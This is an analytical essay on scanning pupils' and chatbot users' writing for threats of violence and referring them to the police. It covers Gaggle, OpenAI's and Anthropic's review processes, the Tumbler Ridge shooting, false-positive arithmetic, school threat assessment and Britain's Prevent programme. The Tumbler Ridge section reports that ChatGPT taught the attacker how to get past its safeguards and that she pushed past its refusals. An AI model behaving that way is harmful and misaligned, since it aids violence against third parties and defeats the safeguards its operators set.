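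Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research institute RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. To measure the benefit, researchers could compare similar districts with and without scanning, or districts that start at different times. Such a study would need a great many schools, because suicides are rare and attacks are rarer still. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, says more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond to them. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor.

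### Pupils who were never flagged

Scanning may also change what the other pupils write. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after learning about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Student journalists in Lawrence argued that the scanning would discourage critical reporting on school staff, according to the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. The district agreed to exempt them, but the lawsuit alleges that it never did. Dunn (2025) reports in *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* that the pupils also claim Gaggle intercepts appeals for help meant for a teacher or another trusted adult.

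Accounts like these show that some pupils hold back, but not how many. If many do, the screening also becomes less effective, because it can't detect a worried pupil who stops writing on a school account. The Vancouver counsellor has noticed that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

Gay and transgender pupils face an added risk from flags, which can out them to school staff or family. The Vancouver records potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. Reporters saw those records only because the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted documents. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board dropped Gaggle in 2023, even though most staff had found it helpful.

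Poorer pupils are more exposed for another reason, which EFF raised in the Marana case. Teenagers whose families can't afford a laptop have to use the school's device for their private writing. The software therefore reads more of what they write, and will wrongly flag them more often even if it treats everyone's words alike. It is less clear whether it also flags some racial groups more often. ProPublica found that police in one Tennessee county disproportionately arrested Black and disabled pupils over alleged threats, but those figures include remarks made aloud, so they don't show whom the software flags.

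Schools and colleges bought a service called Social Sentinel to scan social media for threats. Its founder, Gary Margolis, told Education Week (2019) that it was unfair to dwell on false positives, because any harm they did was small compared with the benefits. He cited a college student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot his professor. In 2022 the Dallas Morning News reported that colleges had also used the service to watch student protests. More accurate software would not have protected those students, because the colleges were no longer looking only for violence.

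## How AI companies scan chatbot conversations and report users to the police

When Gaggle flags a pupil, somebody at the school usually knows him and can ask what he meant. An AI company has nobody to ask, so its staff have only the conversation, some account details and whatever else the user has typed to help them decide whether to do nothing, close the account or tell the police.

### From a message to a referral

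OpenAI has described its process in more detail than Anthropic has. Software makes the first selection. Besides classifiers and blocklists, OpenAI uses hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints with those of known harmful material. It also uses reasoning models, which work through a question in steps before answering and so can assess a longer passage. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines these tools or how much each one flags.

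Trained staff then read the flagged exchange in context and either dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If a user breaks the rules on violence, OpenAI closes their account and may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal these decisions.

Most cases end there. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators look further and rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. When OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. In its account of the process, OpenAI describes appeals against bans and other penalties but not against referrals, and a user may first learn of a referral when officers arrive.

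This policy has become firmer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated only that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It also stated that OpenAI did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. School officials in Polk County chose differently, and 72 of their Gaggle alerts led to involuntary hospitalisation. The two groups of users are hard to separate, though, because some people who plan to kill others also plan to die.

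OpenAI has also been adding milder responses than calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if the company closes the child's account over violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A mistaken alert to a parent does less harm than a mistaken call to the police, and a parent may know at once that their child is writing a horror story.

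Another new measure doesn't require OpenAI to predict which users are dangerous. ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This will annoy historians and crime writers, because the limit applies whatever the user's reason for asking.

### Too few people to read the chats

In 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up. Sarah, one of the people in the article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

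In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, fairly accurate software flagged about 1.2 million people a year. Reading each person's chats for five minutes would take 100,000 hours, or about 56 people working full time. Five minutes is too short to read a conversation that has gone on for weeks, and at an hour each, the company would need nearly 700 people. Neither group is tiny, but OpenAI could afford to employ either.

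A backlog of flagged chats can cause a false negative even if every reviewer has perfect judgment. If someone plans an attack for Friday and a reviewer doesn't read his flagged chat until the following Monday, any report to the police will come too late to prevent it. A published accuracy rate would not reveal this problem unless the company also published how long flagged chats wait for review.

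The alternative is to send reviewers fewer flags or give them less time for each. Less time is a particular problem for the warning signs OpenAI now wants to use, which appear only across long conversations that take longer to read.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's rule for emergencies allows it to give a user's data to the authorities when it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. However, Anthropic has not published the criteria its reviewers use to decide whether an angry message meets that standard.

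Anthropic's past referrals give some idea of what it treats as an emergency. The man in Namyangju was at home in South Korea when he typed that he would blow up the company's headquarters in San Francisco, so he plainly couldn't have done it that day. Officers reached his home eight days after he wrote the message, which would have been far too late if he had been planning something for that week. Anthropic either has a broad idea of an emergency or prefers to let the police decide when someone names a target, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

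That referral also reached the local police through the FBI. OpenAI's report on a Brazilian user went through the FBI and Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The officers who finally receive such a report know less about the conversation than the first reviewer did, but they may take the report more seriously because it comes from the FBI.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond (2026) quotes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

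About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of an earlier Wall Street Journal article. The managers decided against it. OpenAI closed the account but concluded that the user's activity did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

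She opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the attack. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, refers to "various accounts".

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a teacher before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded.

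The next day OpenAI's representatives met officials of the British Columbia government to discuss opening an office in Canada, a meeting they had arranged weeks earlier. The government said that OpenAI did not tell any of its members that the company might have evidence about the shootings, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The RCMP later confirmed that the company had reached them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI probably had no regular contact at the RCMP, since it had to ask for one, and this may have made a referral in June 2025 less likely.

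In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police about the account it had banned. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. OpenAI has since set up a direct channel to the Canadian police.

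The case is a false negative only at the last stage, when the company decided whether to call the police. The software picked out the right person from hundreds of millions. Some of the staff who read her chats wanted the police involved, and the company thought the chats serious enough to ban her. Better detection software would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because someone would still have had to decide whether to call the police.

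The ban seems to have achieved very little. She kept using ChatGPT through a new account, and OpenAI lost track of her because it did not connect that account with the one it had closed. A ban protects people if the user needs the chatbot to carry out an attack and can't get back in, but otherwise it mainly ends the company's own involvement.

Who made the decision is in dispute. The victims' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended a referral, but that the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was "absolutely false" and that neither Lehane nor public relations played any role in the decision. In his published reply, he didn't say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

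Journalists later obtained some of the chats. In September the American magazine *Mother Jones* found that Van Rootselaar had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). The reporter also learned that the chatbot had taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

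In December, The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) analysed the chat record and found that she had planned violence and role-played or imagined mass shootings in dozens of chats, and had pushed past ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

This is stronger evidence than a single outburst. Most school attackers plan beforehand, and someone who keeps returning to the subject for months is showing more than a passing mood. But the same record contains role-play, which many harmless people also enjoy, and a novelist may well rephrase a request that the chatbot has refused. Judging how alarming the record should have looked requires knowing how many other users have dozens of chats like these and never hurt anyone. OpenAI could count them, but it has published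 no such figure.

The reviewers in June 2025 also knew much less than anyone who reads the chats today, because they could see only what she had written by then and did not know how it would end. A dozen employees argued about the account and the company closed it, so "ignored" is a harsh word for what happened that month. It better describes the following months, when OpenAI had her name but nobody was looking at her case.

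Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved the eight victims, because the police never made the visit it might have prompted. Eby thinks OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack. Perhaps it did, but officers would have had to find something in the summer of 2025 that kept the attacker away from guns until the following February. CIPPIC notes that the authorities are also investigating the mental health support available and her access to weapons at home.

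### Target, means and timing

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, to explain how it had changed its criteria for referring users to the police. A user's chats might now justify a referral even if they did not discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence".

Those three details were worth looking for because someone who has settled on whom he will attack, with what and when is usually closer to acting than someone who is only furious. The details also separate him from the many people who type threats and mean nothing by them. In the invented example of chatbot users who make threats, attackers made only about 0.25% of the threats. Looking for a place, a date and questions about a weapon raised the share of correct flags to 23%.

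Careful attackers leave out the details that the stricter rule requires. In that example, the rule missed 120 of the 300 attackers who had typed a threat, and more flexible criteria could find some of them. If reviewers have other good evidence, such as months of planning, they may find these attackers without referring vast numbers of harmless people. If they have only a general feeling that a user is the type to commit violence, they will be profiling again. OpenAI has not published its new criteria, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to what its reviewers do.

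The reviewers in June 2025 may have applied the old test correctly. Van Rootselaar's attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. According to Global News, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". But BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company now says it would refer the same messages to the police if it discovered them today. The policy still uses the word "imminent", but the word must now cover much more than it used to.

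According to OpenAI's letter, the company changed its criteria "several months" before 26 February 2026, which means before the attack. For some time, then, it had a looser rule and a banned account that might have met it. Reviewing old bans under the new rule might have led the company back to her, a possibility that has received less attention than the June decision.

Solomon later asked OpenAI to do that and to send the RCMP any old cases that met the new standard. He said that Altman had agreed, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Such a search could also turn up many people who wrote something alarming a year ago and have lived peacefully since. The year without violence is evidence in their favour, and a reviewer would have to take it into account before reporting them to the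 police.

### Users who had the police at the door

The cases of users whom AI companies reported to the police show what can happen when companies report alarming chats. After Tumbler Ridge, it is easy to think that they should report every one.

In San Francisco, a man came under suspicion over remarks about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said he had been joking, and he was not charged. Neither fact establishes what he intended. He would probably have said he was joking even if he had been serious, and authorities can decline to pursue a case for many reasons. He is probably a false positive, because people rarely carry out such threats, but nobody has shown that he is.

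A Florida woman faces a felony charge after allegedly telling Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. She reportedly said that she uses AI like a "diary". Neither the messages nor her explanation proves that she intended to attack anyone or that she is guilty.

In her case, "false positive" can refer to either of two predictions. If the company flagged her for having written a threat, the flag was right, provided the arrest report quotes her accurately. If it flagged her as a future attacker, neither a conviction nor an acquittal would show whether it was right, because the charge is about the written threat. Her later behaviour would not show this either, because the arrest changed what she would have done next.

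Still, "diary" is a better defence than it may sound, because someone writing a diary doesn't expect to leak a plan to anybody. But people do write their real intentions in diaries. The deciding factor is how often such an entry comes before an attack, and researchers have never measured this for chatbots.

In the most serious of these cases, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. They accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody. Since his release on 13 August, he has had to wear an electronic bracelet and may not go near his son. Rijo, who draws on a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report, adds that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt.

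The detention, the bracelet and the ban on contact are established, while the plan remains an allegation. Two months of chats about killing a particular child would be much stronger evidence than one angry sentence, and few people would want a company to keep quiet about them. But the court has kept the father and son apart, so if the boy comes to no harm, that won't show whether OpenAI saved his life or separated him from a harmless father.

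The farmer's lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because the same message could mean something different depending on whether the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or the man had just refused its advice to call a helpline. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation for this reason, and a judge needs it at least as much as they do.

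The man in Namyangju is still the clearest false positive, though even in his case the police could conclude only that he was not a danger in December.

### What the figure of 200 referrals leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. The company claims that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

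Rijo found that it supports that claim with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt, and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Neither is a good example of a referral known to have stopped a plot. The farmer also cannot be one of the 200. If he spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began.

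The company did not publish which countries or agencies received the reports, how many involved a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or charge. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flexible criteria have led to more referrals. It also did not say how many flags its staff reviewed, how many they dismissed, or how many of their decisions later proved wrong.

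Even Gaggle, whose claims about saved lives are hard to believe, publishes how many items its staff read and how many incidents they pass on to schools. Readers can at least use those figures to calculate how much the reviewers throw out.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. According to Rijo, the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect violence and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed itself to particular figures. These would be the most useful:

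| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Users scanned, and users the software flagged | How much the software flags before anyone reads the chats |
| Flags that staff read, and how long each waited | Whether the reviewers are keeping up |
| Flags that staff dismissed | How far human reading narrows the list |
| Bans for violence, and successful appeals | A minimum number of mistaken bans |
| Referrals by country, and how many lacked a target, means or time | What the flexible criteria have added |
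| What the police found, including nothing | A rough share of referrals that uncovered a danger |
| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and what OpenAI did about each | How many the system missed, and at which stage |

The examples should include mistakes. A company that chooses its own anonymised cases will prefer those in which officers found a gun, and a report made up only of those would be as one-sided as the case files of past attackers.

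The row on police findings depends on officers telling the company what happened, which some may not be allowed to do. It also can't solve the selective-outcome problem. Better evidence would come from users like Van Rootselaar in June 2025, whose chats staff debated but did not refer to the police. If one of 500 such users later attacked someone, that would give a rough idea of the risk among people just below the threshold.

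To follow up the users its staff decided not to report, OpenAI would have to compare their names with police records. This would be awkward, because giving the police a list of names is very close to reporting them. Outside researchers bound by confidentiality could do the matching and publish only the totals.

### Who should decide

The people most affected by Tumbler Ridge believe that OpenAI had enough information and cared too much about its image. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the victims and their families, says that Lehane was thinking about political and public relations fallout instead of the community's safety. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province now takes a similar position and is suing the company for failing to warn the police. Eby has called it unacceptable that companies decide on their own whether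 to report such concerns.

Critics of reporting duties worry first about the privacy of other users. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes on his blog (2026) that the wish to hold someone responsible is understandable, but he warns that making AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations to the police creates its own risks. He would rather require the companies to be open about how they handle such cases.

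The families and Geist both have a point, though they are partly addressing different questions. The families are concerned with one user whom trained staff had read about and worried over, while Geist is concerned with how all users would be affected if the law punished companies for failing to report. Such a law would probably lead companies to report too many people, for fear of being blamed for the one they missed. More than 30 people who were at the school have sued OpenAI since April. Someone the police visit by mistake is much less likely to sue, or even to find out why the officers came.

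Reporting more users to the police might also drive some dangerous ones away. A person who knows that OpenAI reads flagged ChatGPT conversations can download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no company sees what he types. The users who stay will include many who didn't know their chats could be read, such as an unhappy teenager who thinks of the chatbot as a friend.

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps to run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that looks for risks from AI. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who make money from the technology. He wants an independent authority to oversee the companies and a rule requiring them to report violent threats. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Q107 that technology companies have given internal safety rules a lower priority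 since Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022.

Kwon answers that the staff care deeply about keeping people safe and know that they may think about one decision for the rest of their lives. That is surely true of many of them, and it would explain why a dozen people spent time on a single account. But it doesn't answer Marple, because people who care can still be wrong, and outsiders can't find out how often they are.

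Canada has taken a small step towards an outside check. In April 2026 Solomon announced that the country's AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The protocols should show the institute what reviewers are supposed to do with an account like Van Rootselaar's. To find out how often reviewers judge cases correctly, the institute would also need a sample of those cases, including ones the reviewers dismissed.

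## Where to set the cut-off and what human review adds

A company that is afraid of missing an attacker can lower its cut-off, but it will then flag more harmless people as well.

Suppose software screens a million people, 1,000 of whom will attack someone. Suppose too that it is as accurate as the invented program in the 10,000-person example, which caught 90% of attackers and flagged 10% of everyone else. If both groups' scores follow the bell curve, other cut-offs would give these results:

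| Share of harmless people flagged | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | False positives | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 995 | 5 | 499,500 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 594 | 406 | 9,990 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 299 | 701 | 999 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 124 | 876 | 100 | 55% |

The company would have to flag everybody to be sure of missing no attacker, and nobody to be sure of never flagging a harmless person. Better software would improve the results at every cut-off, but somebody would still have to choose one. That means deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other, which data about attackers can't settle. OpenAI in effect lowered its cut-off when it stopped requiring a target, a means and a time.

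### How likely is likely enough?

A reviewer estimates the probability p that a flagged person will commit violence. C(false positive) is the harm of acting against someone harmless, and C(false negative) is the harm of leaving a dangerous person alone.

1. If she acts, she does harm only when the person is harmless, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false positive).
2. If she does nothing, the expected harm is p × C(false negative).
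3. She should act when doing nothing is worse, which means p × C(false negative) > (1 − p) × C(false positive).
4. Rearranging gives the cut-off:

p > C(false positive) ÷ [C(false positive) + C(false negative)]

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded welfare call, the reviewer should call whenever p is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that cut-off, the policy can be right even if 999 out of 1,000 calls go to harmless people. So a low PPV isn't enough to condemn a screening system, because it also matters what happens to the people on the list.

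The same 0.1% can't justify locking anyone up, because detention does far more harm to an innocent person than a phone call. The ratios in the first three rows below are invented, and the last comes from the old maxim about letting ten guilty men go free.

| Action | How many times as bad a miss is as acting against a harmless person | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare call | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Police visit | 100 | 1% |
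| A year's detention | 10 | 9% |
| Punishment, under the maxim | 0.1 | 91% |

Livermore and colleagues imagined a 95%-accurate test that was correct for 1.9% of the people it flagged. By these weights, that rate is high enough to justify a police visit but far too low to justify detention.

The rule assumes that acting always prevents the violence. Nobody knows how many attacks a welfare call stops, but if it stopped only one in ten, its benefit would be a tenth as large and the cut-off would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. A less effective action therefore needs stronger evidence, even if it is fairly harmless.

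The cut-off also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A company that counted only its own losses, such as lawsuits after a missed attack, would report far more people than the public would want.

### Adding a second stage

In the example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, about 0.075% of the software's flags were correct, just short of the 0.1% needed for a welfare call. Suppose human reviewers read every flagged chat and pass on 80% of the attackers but only 1% of the harmless users.

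| | Would attack | Would not attack | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 900 | 1,199,999 | 0.075% |
| After the reviewers | 720 | 12,000 | 5.7% |

Human review raises the PPV to about 6%. The reviewers' likelihood ratio is 80 (80% divided by 1%), which turns odds of 1 to 1,333 into about 1 to 17. A police visit now passes the test, but a year's detention still fails it. The reviewers also dismiss 180 attackers, in addition to the 100 the software missed.

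This calculation assumes that the software and the reviewers make independent mistakes, so that reviewers can clear a harmless user just as easily whether or not the software has flagged him. That is unlikely when both read the same text. The software flagged those 1.2 million people because their messages looked like an attacker's, and they will probably look that way to a person too. If the reviewers passed on 10% of the harmless users instead of 1%, the list would contain 120,000 of them and the PPV would be 0.6%. If they passed on half, the PPV would be 0.12%. A second reviewer reading the same transcript would have the same trouble. School officials in Lawrence dismissed most of the alerts that Gaggle's own reviewers had let through.

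It helps to know things that aren't in the text, such as whether the person can get a weapon, what he says when asked about the message and whether his family is worried. Suppose police look into all 12,720 people on the reviewers' list and find that half of the attackers, but only 5% of the harmless people, have recently acquired a weapon. The group with new weapons then contains 360 attackers and 600 harmless people, so 37.5% of them are dangerous. Among the rest, the share is about 3%.

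A referral is partly a way for an AI company to get these missing facts, which is a reason to make the first contact as mild as possible.

### How school teams judge a threat

Many American schools already gather such facts about pupils who make threats. The best-studied method is the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, often called the Virginia model. A group led by the forensic psychologist Dewey Cornell developed it after a 1999 FBI conference on school shootings, according to the University of Virginia (2020).

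A team of school staff interviews the pupil who made the threat, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words. The standard questions include what the pupil meant and what he is going to do now. The team then puts the case into one of four classes, which Cornell (2025), in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*, sets out in a decision tree:

| Class | What the team finds | What it does |
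|---|---|---|
| No threat | A false rumour, or no intent to harm | Offers help if the pupil needs it |
| Transient | A joke or an outburst that the pupil can put right | Resolves the dispute |
| Serious substantive | Intent to fight | Protects and warns the victim, mediates |
| Very serious substantive | Intent to shoot, stab, kill or badly injure | Also brings in police, screens the pupil's mental health and writes a safety plan |

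Cornell trains teams with an example about a pupil called Ben. Two classmates report that Ben said in the library that he was going to kill Caleb. In one version, Ben was talking about the video game Fortnite, so there was no threat. In another, he was angry about a basketball game and is sorry, which makes the threat transient. In a third, he expects a fight if Caleb keeps taunting him, which makes the threat serious. In the fourth, Ben denies everything, but the school's police officer explains that the boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumoured to have a gun, so the team should treat the threat as very serious. The classmates' report is the same in all four versions, so software that had only the report would have to give them the same score.

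### What happened after the threats

Two recent studies followed large numbers of cases. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, by Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), covers 1,692 schools in Florida, and *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 166 schools in five states.

| | Florida | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Cases assessed | 14,126 | 2,349 |
| Cases followed by an attack | 1,533 (10.9%) | 234 (10%) |
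| Attacks with a serious injury | 38 | 7 |

Other studies have found rates from 0.5% to 17%. "Attack" is used broadly here, as Cornell says that most of the threats pupils tried to carry out involved fights. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, a review for the research organisation CNA, reports that 57 of the 234 attacks in the five-state study were averted.

The teams' judgments helped predict attempted attacks. Daviess reports that pupils attempted an attack after 29% to 30% of very serious threats and 22% to 33% of serious ones, compared with 7% to 8% of transient ones. The gap might have been wider if the teams had not taken protective action in the cases that worried them most.

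Yet transient threats are so common that they still lead to many attacks. In Cornell's figures for 22,307 Florida cases, teams classed 64% as transient and 18% as substantive. Applying the attack rates to that mix suggests that roughly half of all attacks followed a threat that the team had not taken seriously. Daviess judges the teams more favourably, concluding that they correctly identified most of the pupils who went on to attempt violence. Missing an attack in this way is tolerable when the attack is a playground fight.

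The studies provide very little evidence on whether threat assessment prevents school shootings. Cornell reports no shootings or deaths after threats that teams handled with his model. But he also calculates that an average American school would have a shooting homicide once in 5,909 years. At that rate, the 1,692 schools in the Florida study would together have one about every three and a half years, so a year or two without one would be likely with or without the teams. Threat assessment can also fail. In 2013 a Colorado pupil whom a school team had rated a "low-level risk" killed another student and himself. Daviess notes that the team had not considered all the available information and did too little to follow up.

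The evidence on punishment is better. In a randomised trial, pupils at schools using the model were more likely than others to get counselling and less likely to get a long suspension or a transfer. Another study found that long-term suspensions fell by 52% after schools adopted it, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. A 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools found no such reduction from greater use of threat assessment in general. Short suspensions remain common, given to 26% of assessed pupils in Florida and 43% in Virginia. Police or courts took action in only 1% to 2% of cases.

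Cornell discloses a financial interest in the guidelines, and his own group carried out much of the research. He reports that racial gaps in suspension shrink or disappear when schools use the guidelines. In his Florida data, suspension rates were nearly equal (27% of Black pupils and 26% of white pupils), but 2.9% of Black pupils faced court charges, compared with 1.2% of white pupils.

### Britain's Prevent programme

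The British government runs a much broader system called Prevent, which tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. The law requires schools, hospitals, councils and prisons to look out for people at risk, and anyone can refer a person to the police. Specialist officers decide whether to send the case to Channel, a local panel of police, teachers, social workers and health staff that can offer support such as mentoring. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that a referral does not create a criminal record and that people can refuse Channel's help.

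Prevent has a different cut-off at each stage. Official advice tells teachers and doctors that an unnecessary referral is far better than a missed one. Police then need a reasonable suspicion of a Prevent issue, "however minor", to gather more information. Before sending the case to a panel, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. This fits the cost rule well, since the evidence required increases with the intrusion.

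The table's figures for the year to March 2024 come from *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an official review by the lawyer David Anderson. The figures for the following year are from the Home Office, as reported by The Muslim News.

| Stage | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 6,922 | 8,778 |
| Discussed by a panel | about 900 | 1,727 |
| Adopted by a panel | 512 | 1,472 |
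| Share of referrals adopted | 7% | 17% |

People whose cases are adopted receive support only if they agree to it, or if a parent agrees when the person is a child. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report* (2026) states that police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015 and that just over 5,700 people, about one for every twelve referrals, have consented to support.

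Not all the other referrals were false positives. A teacher who refers a pupil is asking whether he needs help, not forecasting an attack, and Anderson reports that officers send most of the cases they turn down to other services. But those services don't always have anything to offer. Davies (2026) reports in a press notice from the Children's Commissioner for England, *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again*, that about two-thirds of the children referred by schools and colleges came back to them, 93% of those without any support from Prevent.

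### The Southport attacker

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, murdered three girls aged six, seven and nine and stabbed ten other people at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14.

In its first referral, in December 2019, the school reported that he had searched for American school shootings during a lesson, made graphic comments about violence and admitted taking a knife into his previous school ten times to "stab someone". Six days later he went back to that school with a hockey stick, hit a pupil with it and had a knife in his bag. He had also said that the 2017 terrorist bombing of the Manchester Arena was a good thing.

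A police assessor recommended that Channel see the case. The officer handling it and a supervisor chose to keep it with the police instead. Two officers visited the boy at home, noted no extremist views, and closed the case at the end of January. The file doesn't record whether they received his search history or the data from his devices.

In early 2021 the school reported posts he had made about Colonel Gaddafi, the former Libyan leader. Police misspelled the pupil's surname when they logged the referral, and the supervisor recorded finding no earlier one. In April the school reported his interest in the London Bridge attack, the IRA and MI5. This time police knew about the earlier referrals, but concluded there were no new concerns and closed the case again.

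Police assessed the 2021 referrals largely in isolation. A boy reading about Gaddafi is no cause for alarm on its own, but it is more worrying if he has attacked a pupil while carrying a knife and is still reading about political violence. Officers also kept looking for an ideology, so they were partly predicting the wrong outcome, because someone can plan a massacre without any political cause.

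More information alone would not have settled the matter, because people lie in interviews. Anderson's review also covers Ali Harbi Ali, whom Channel did take on in 2014. He hid his real beliefs from his mentor at their only meeting, and nobody arranged another. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess.

### Judging a miss afterwards

Sir Adrian Fulford, the retired judge who led the public inquiry into the Southport attack, found in April 2026 that it was no "bolt of lightning out of a clear blue sky", according to IBTimes UK's *Southport Inquiry Finds the Murders of Three Girls 'Foreseeable and Avoidable'*. One of the missed chances came in March 2022, when police found Rudakubana on a bus with a knife. He told them he wanted to stab someone, but they did not arrest him or search his home, according to Mersey Reporter.

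The officers in 2019 had many files like his, but in hindsight every entry in his looks like a warning, as do the Tumbler Ridge chats. Anderson found that in the year of the first referral, Prevent received 3,203 referrals of people whose ideology was mixed, unstable or unclear, and panels adopted 127 of them, about one in 25. Somebody would have to examine the 3,000 or so others whom Prevent turned away to learn how much his behaviour should have stood out.

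The two-stage example shows how bad this problem could become for an AI company. In it, reviewers dismissed 180 future attackers and about 1.19 million harmless people, or about 6,600 harmless people for every attacker. After each of the 180 attacks, journalists would discover that an employee had read the attacker's chats and closed the case. This would happen even though the reviewers were as accurate as the example assumed.

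Some of the mistakes in the Southport case were visible at the time, though. The assessor who wanted Channel to see the case said so in December 2019, when nobody knew what the boy would do. Experienced staff told Anderson that few similar referrals were as acute. The test for moving a case to the next stage was also deliberately easy to meet, and Anderson thinks this case plainly met it. He is far less sure that a panel would have taken on the case, that the boy's parents would have agreed or that a mentor would have changed him, and he calls the last question "the purest speculation".

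It would be fairer to judge such a decision by removing the outcome from the attacker's file, mixing the file with a hundred others from the same year, and asking experienced officers which cases they would pursue. If nearly all of them picked his, the original officers made a bad mistake. If they picked 40 others first, the problem was the cut-off or the information, and blaming the officers would achieve little.

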